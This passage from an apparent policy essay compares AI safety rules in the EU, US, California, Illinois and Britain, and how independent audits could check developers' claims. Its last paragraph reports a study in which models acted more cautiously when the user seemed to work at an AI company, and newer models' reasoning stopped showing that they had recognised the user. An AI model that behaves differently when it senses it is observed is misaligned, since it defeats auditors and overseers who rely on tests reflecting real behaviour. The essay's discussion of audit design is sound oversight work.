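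Another signatory could choose differently and still comply. The Code does narrow the claim, since signatories can't leave out any danger on its list, and the Code, not the developer, makes the AI Office the reader. Outsiders see less than the AI Office does. For example, OpenAI publishes only a summary of the framework it keeps for the Code, and readers can't use it to trace a particular release decision back to its evidence.

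### The White House accord and release approval

American federal policy has two parts that fit together badly. The public part is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator also checks it, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

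The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It doesn't set qualifications for auditors, specify what they must test or require anyone to publish the findings. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Companies will therefore sign their first audit contracts a month before those standards are due. A developer could meet the first deadline by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow review without violating the accord.

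An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary US programme for testing frontier models before release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that it was in effect a compulsory licence. That month the administration made Anthropic withdraw its newest model, Fable, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Ball's main complaint was that nobody knew the requirements for approval, including the officials who gave it. Officials have since allowed general releases, though Ball expected them to refuse every one until a standard existed. Anthropic's models returned on July 1, and the leading companies have released several more since. But the requirements are still secret. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*,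 that officials would not disclose how the programme works.

Keeping the review criteria secret makes gaming harder, because a developer can't tune a document to criteria it has never seen. But the developer also can't direct its safety work towards those criteria, and a company with good access to officials can still try to persuade the reviewer directly, without leaving a written argument that anyone else could check.

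| Rule | What it fixes | What the developer argues or chooses | Route left most open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Topics of the framework, definition of catastrophe, publication | Thresholds, tests, safeguards | Claim: a lax threshold or a vague promise |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Whether the framework is good enough | Claim: the audit measures the company against its own framework |
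| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Who may audit, and their independence | Whether to have an audit, and from whom | Reviewer: choosing a lenient auditor |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Four dangers, measurable tiers, a written justification | Where the tiers lie, why the risk is acceptable | Structure and evidence: a thin argument, or selected tests |
| White House accord | Four layers of control | Nearly everything within each layer | Reviewer: a friendly auditor whose report stays private |
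| US release approval | In practice, that release needs consent | Safety, against unknown criteria | Reviewer: persuading officials |

The last column is a judgement about where developers could most easily gain by gaming each rule. Nobody has yet documented a developer gaming any of these rules, most of which are too new to have been tested.

### The British committee's proposal

Britain has no law of this kind. In *Guardrails for Growth*, published in November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's ten criticisms of current safeguards. Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company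 applies its own threshold and judges its own compliance. The government's AI Security Institute tests models only when companies cooperate.

The committee wants ministers to decide what risk society should accept, with technical advice from the Institute. A separate regulator could then require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, delay or prohibit release, and pause risky training. Developers of high-risk systems would have to support their claims with evidence before deployment. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

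This would address the claim route more directly than SB 53 or the Code does, because the developer would no longer define acceptable risk. The reassessment rule addresses safety cases that remain in use after the model they describe has changed. Developers could still choose the form of their argument, as owners of high-rise buildings in England can. The weak point is the threshold. American code-writers disliked naming an acceptable number of deaths, and if British ministers settled for a phrase such as "no unacceptable risk", developers would again decide which risks are acceptable.

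### When to turn principles into rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares regulating AI through principles and through specific rules. A principle might be that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might be that developers must test for dangerous abilities with a particular protocol. The trade-offs are much the same as those between outcome-based and prescriptive rules for buildings. The paper advises governments to start with principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, urgently build up the regulator's expertise, and move towards rules over time. This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices.

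American states have taken the first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53 on similar grounds. Governments that act too early may lock in policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which can inform later rules. The report says California still has to settle several questions, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

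The National Law Review article makes a related case for requiring effective controls and independent testing, on the grounds that such requirements should stay relevant longer than detailed instructions for building a model. Ball similarly thought a federal safety standard published in June might be irrelevant by September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), when Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2024, he objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting.

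The British committee and Newsom's panel, however, both think companies have set their own standards for long enough. Some in industry also support firmer rules. OpenAI backed both California audit laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements. Although Ball has doubts about standards, he compares AI with cryptocurrency, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement.

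People who work on audits disagree about how a legal duty affects companies' behaviour. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements prevent companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess themselves to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the company, since a duty raises the effort of one that would have done nothing and may lower the effort of one that was already trying.

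The argument for waiting is weaker than it was in 2024 because the United States has mostly adopted broad principles without the close supervision and capable regulator that Schuett and colleagues paired with them. California's emergency services office receives summaries of risk assessments but doesn't approve models. Ball reported in June that staff at the federal centre for AI standards were under a stop-work order. New Zealand's building code similarly combined broad objectives with approvers who couldn't judge the new methods. Learning from disclosure is also a problem, because if developers choose which results to disclose, the rules that governments later base on those results will reflect their selection.

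Nobody knows which score on a hacking test predicts a real attack, so a threshold set in law today could be badly wrong. Lawmakers can still require that an official assign the auditor, or that developers declare their tests before running them, because neither rule depends on knowing that score.

### Whether outsiders can check the evidence

The public has to trust even a well-chosen auditor, and several proposals would let others check the auditor's work. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge their quality. She also wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the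 company's own safety staff and full control over what it writes.

Repeated checks by separate groups would help most against selectively reported evidence. If one group runs its own hacking tasks and gets a much higher score than the developer reported, readers learn that something is wrong without having to find the missing tests. The Illinois bill takes a small step in this direction by requiring machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, which make companies easier to compare. But the bill lets developers redact audit reports to protect trade secrets and security, and in the Senate's text the state agency and the attorney general also receive redacted copies.

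Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Yet he is wary of placing auditors inside companies, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed in September, because auditors who befriend staff find it hard to criticise them. A regulator may need to rotate auditors so that they learn enough about a company without losing their independence. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and people with those skills are scarce.

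Auditors may also depend on the companies for computing power. According to an article on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free AI credits from OpenAI, and METR ran the analysis on a model from the same family as the attackers. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and they did embarrass OpenAI, but an auditor who needs the developer's model to read the developer's logs can't easily rule out that the model overlooks faults in its own family. Newsom's panel suggested a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service that could in time give auditors an alternative.

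Even a well-funded outside auditor who tests under their own name might see better behaviour from a model than the public does. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' reasoning sometimes mentioned recognising the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling finds problems only after they have happened, and says the field doesn't really know how to solve the wider problem.
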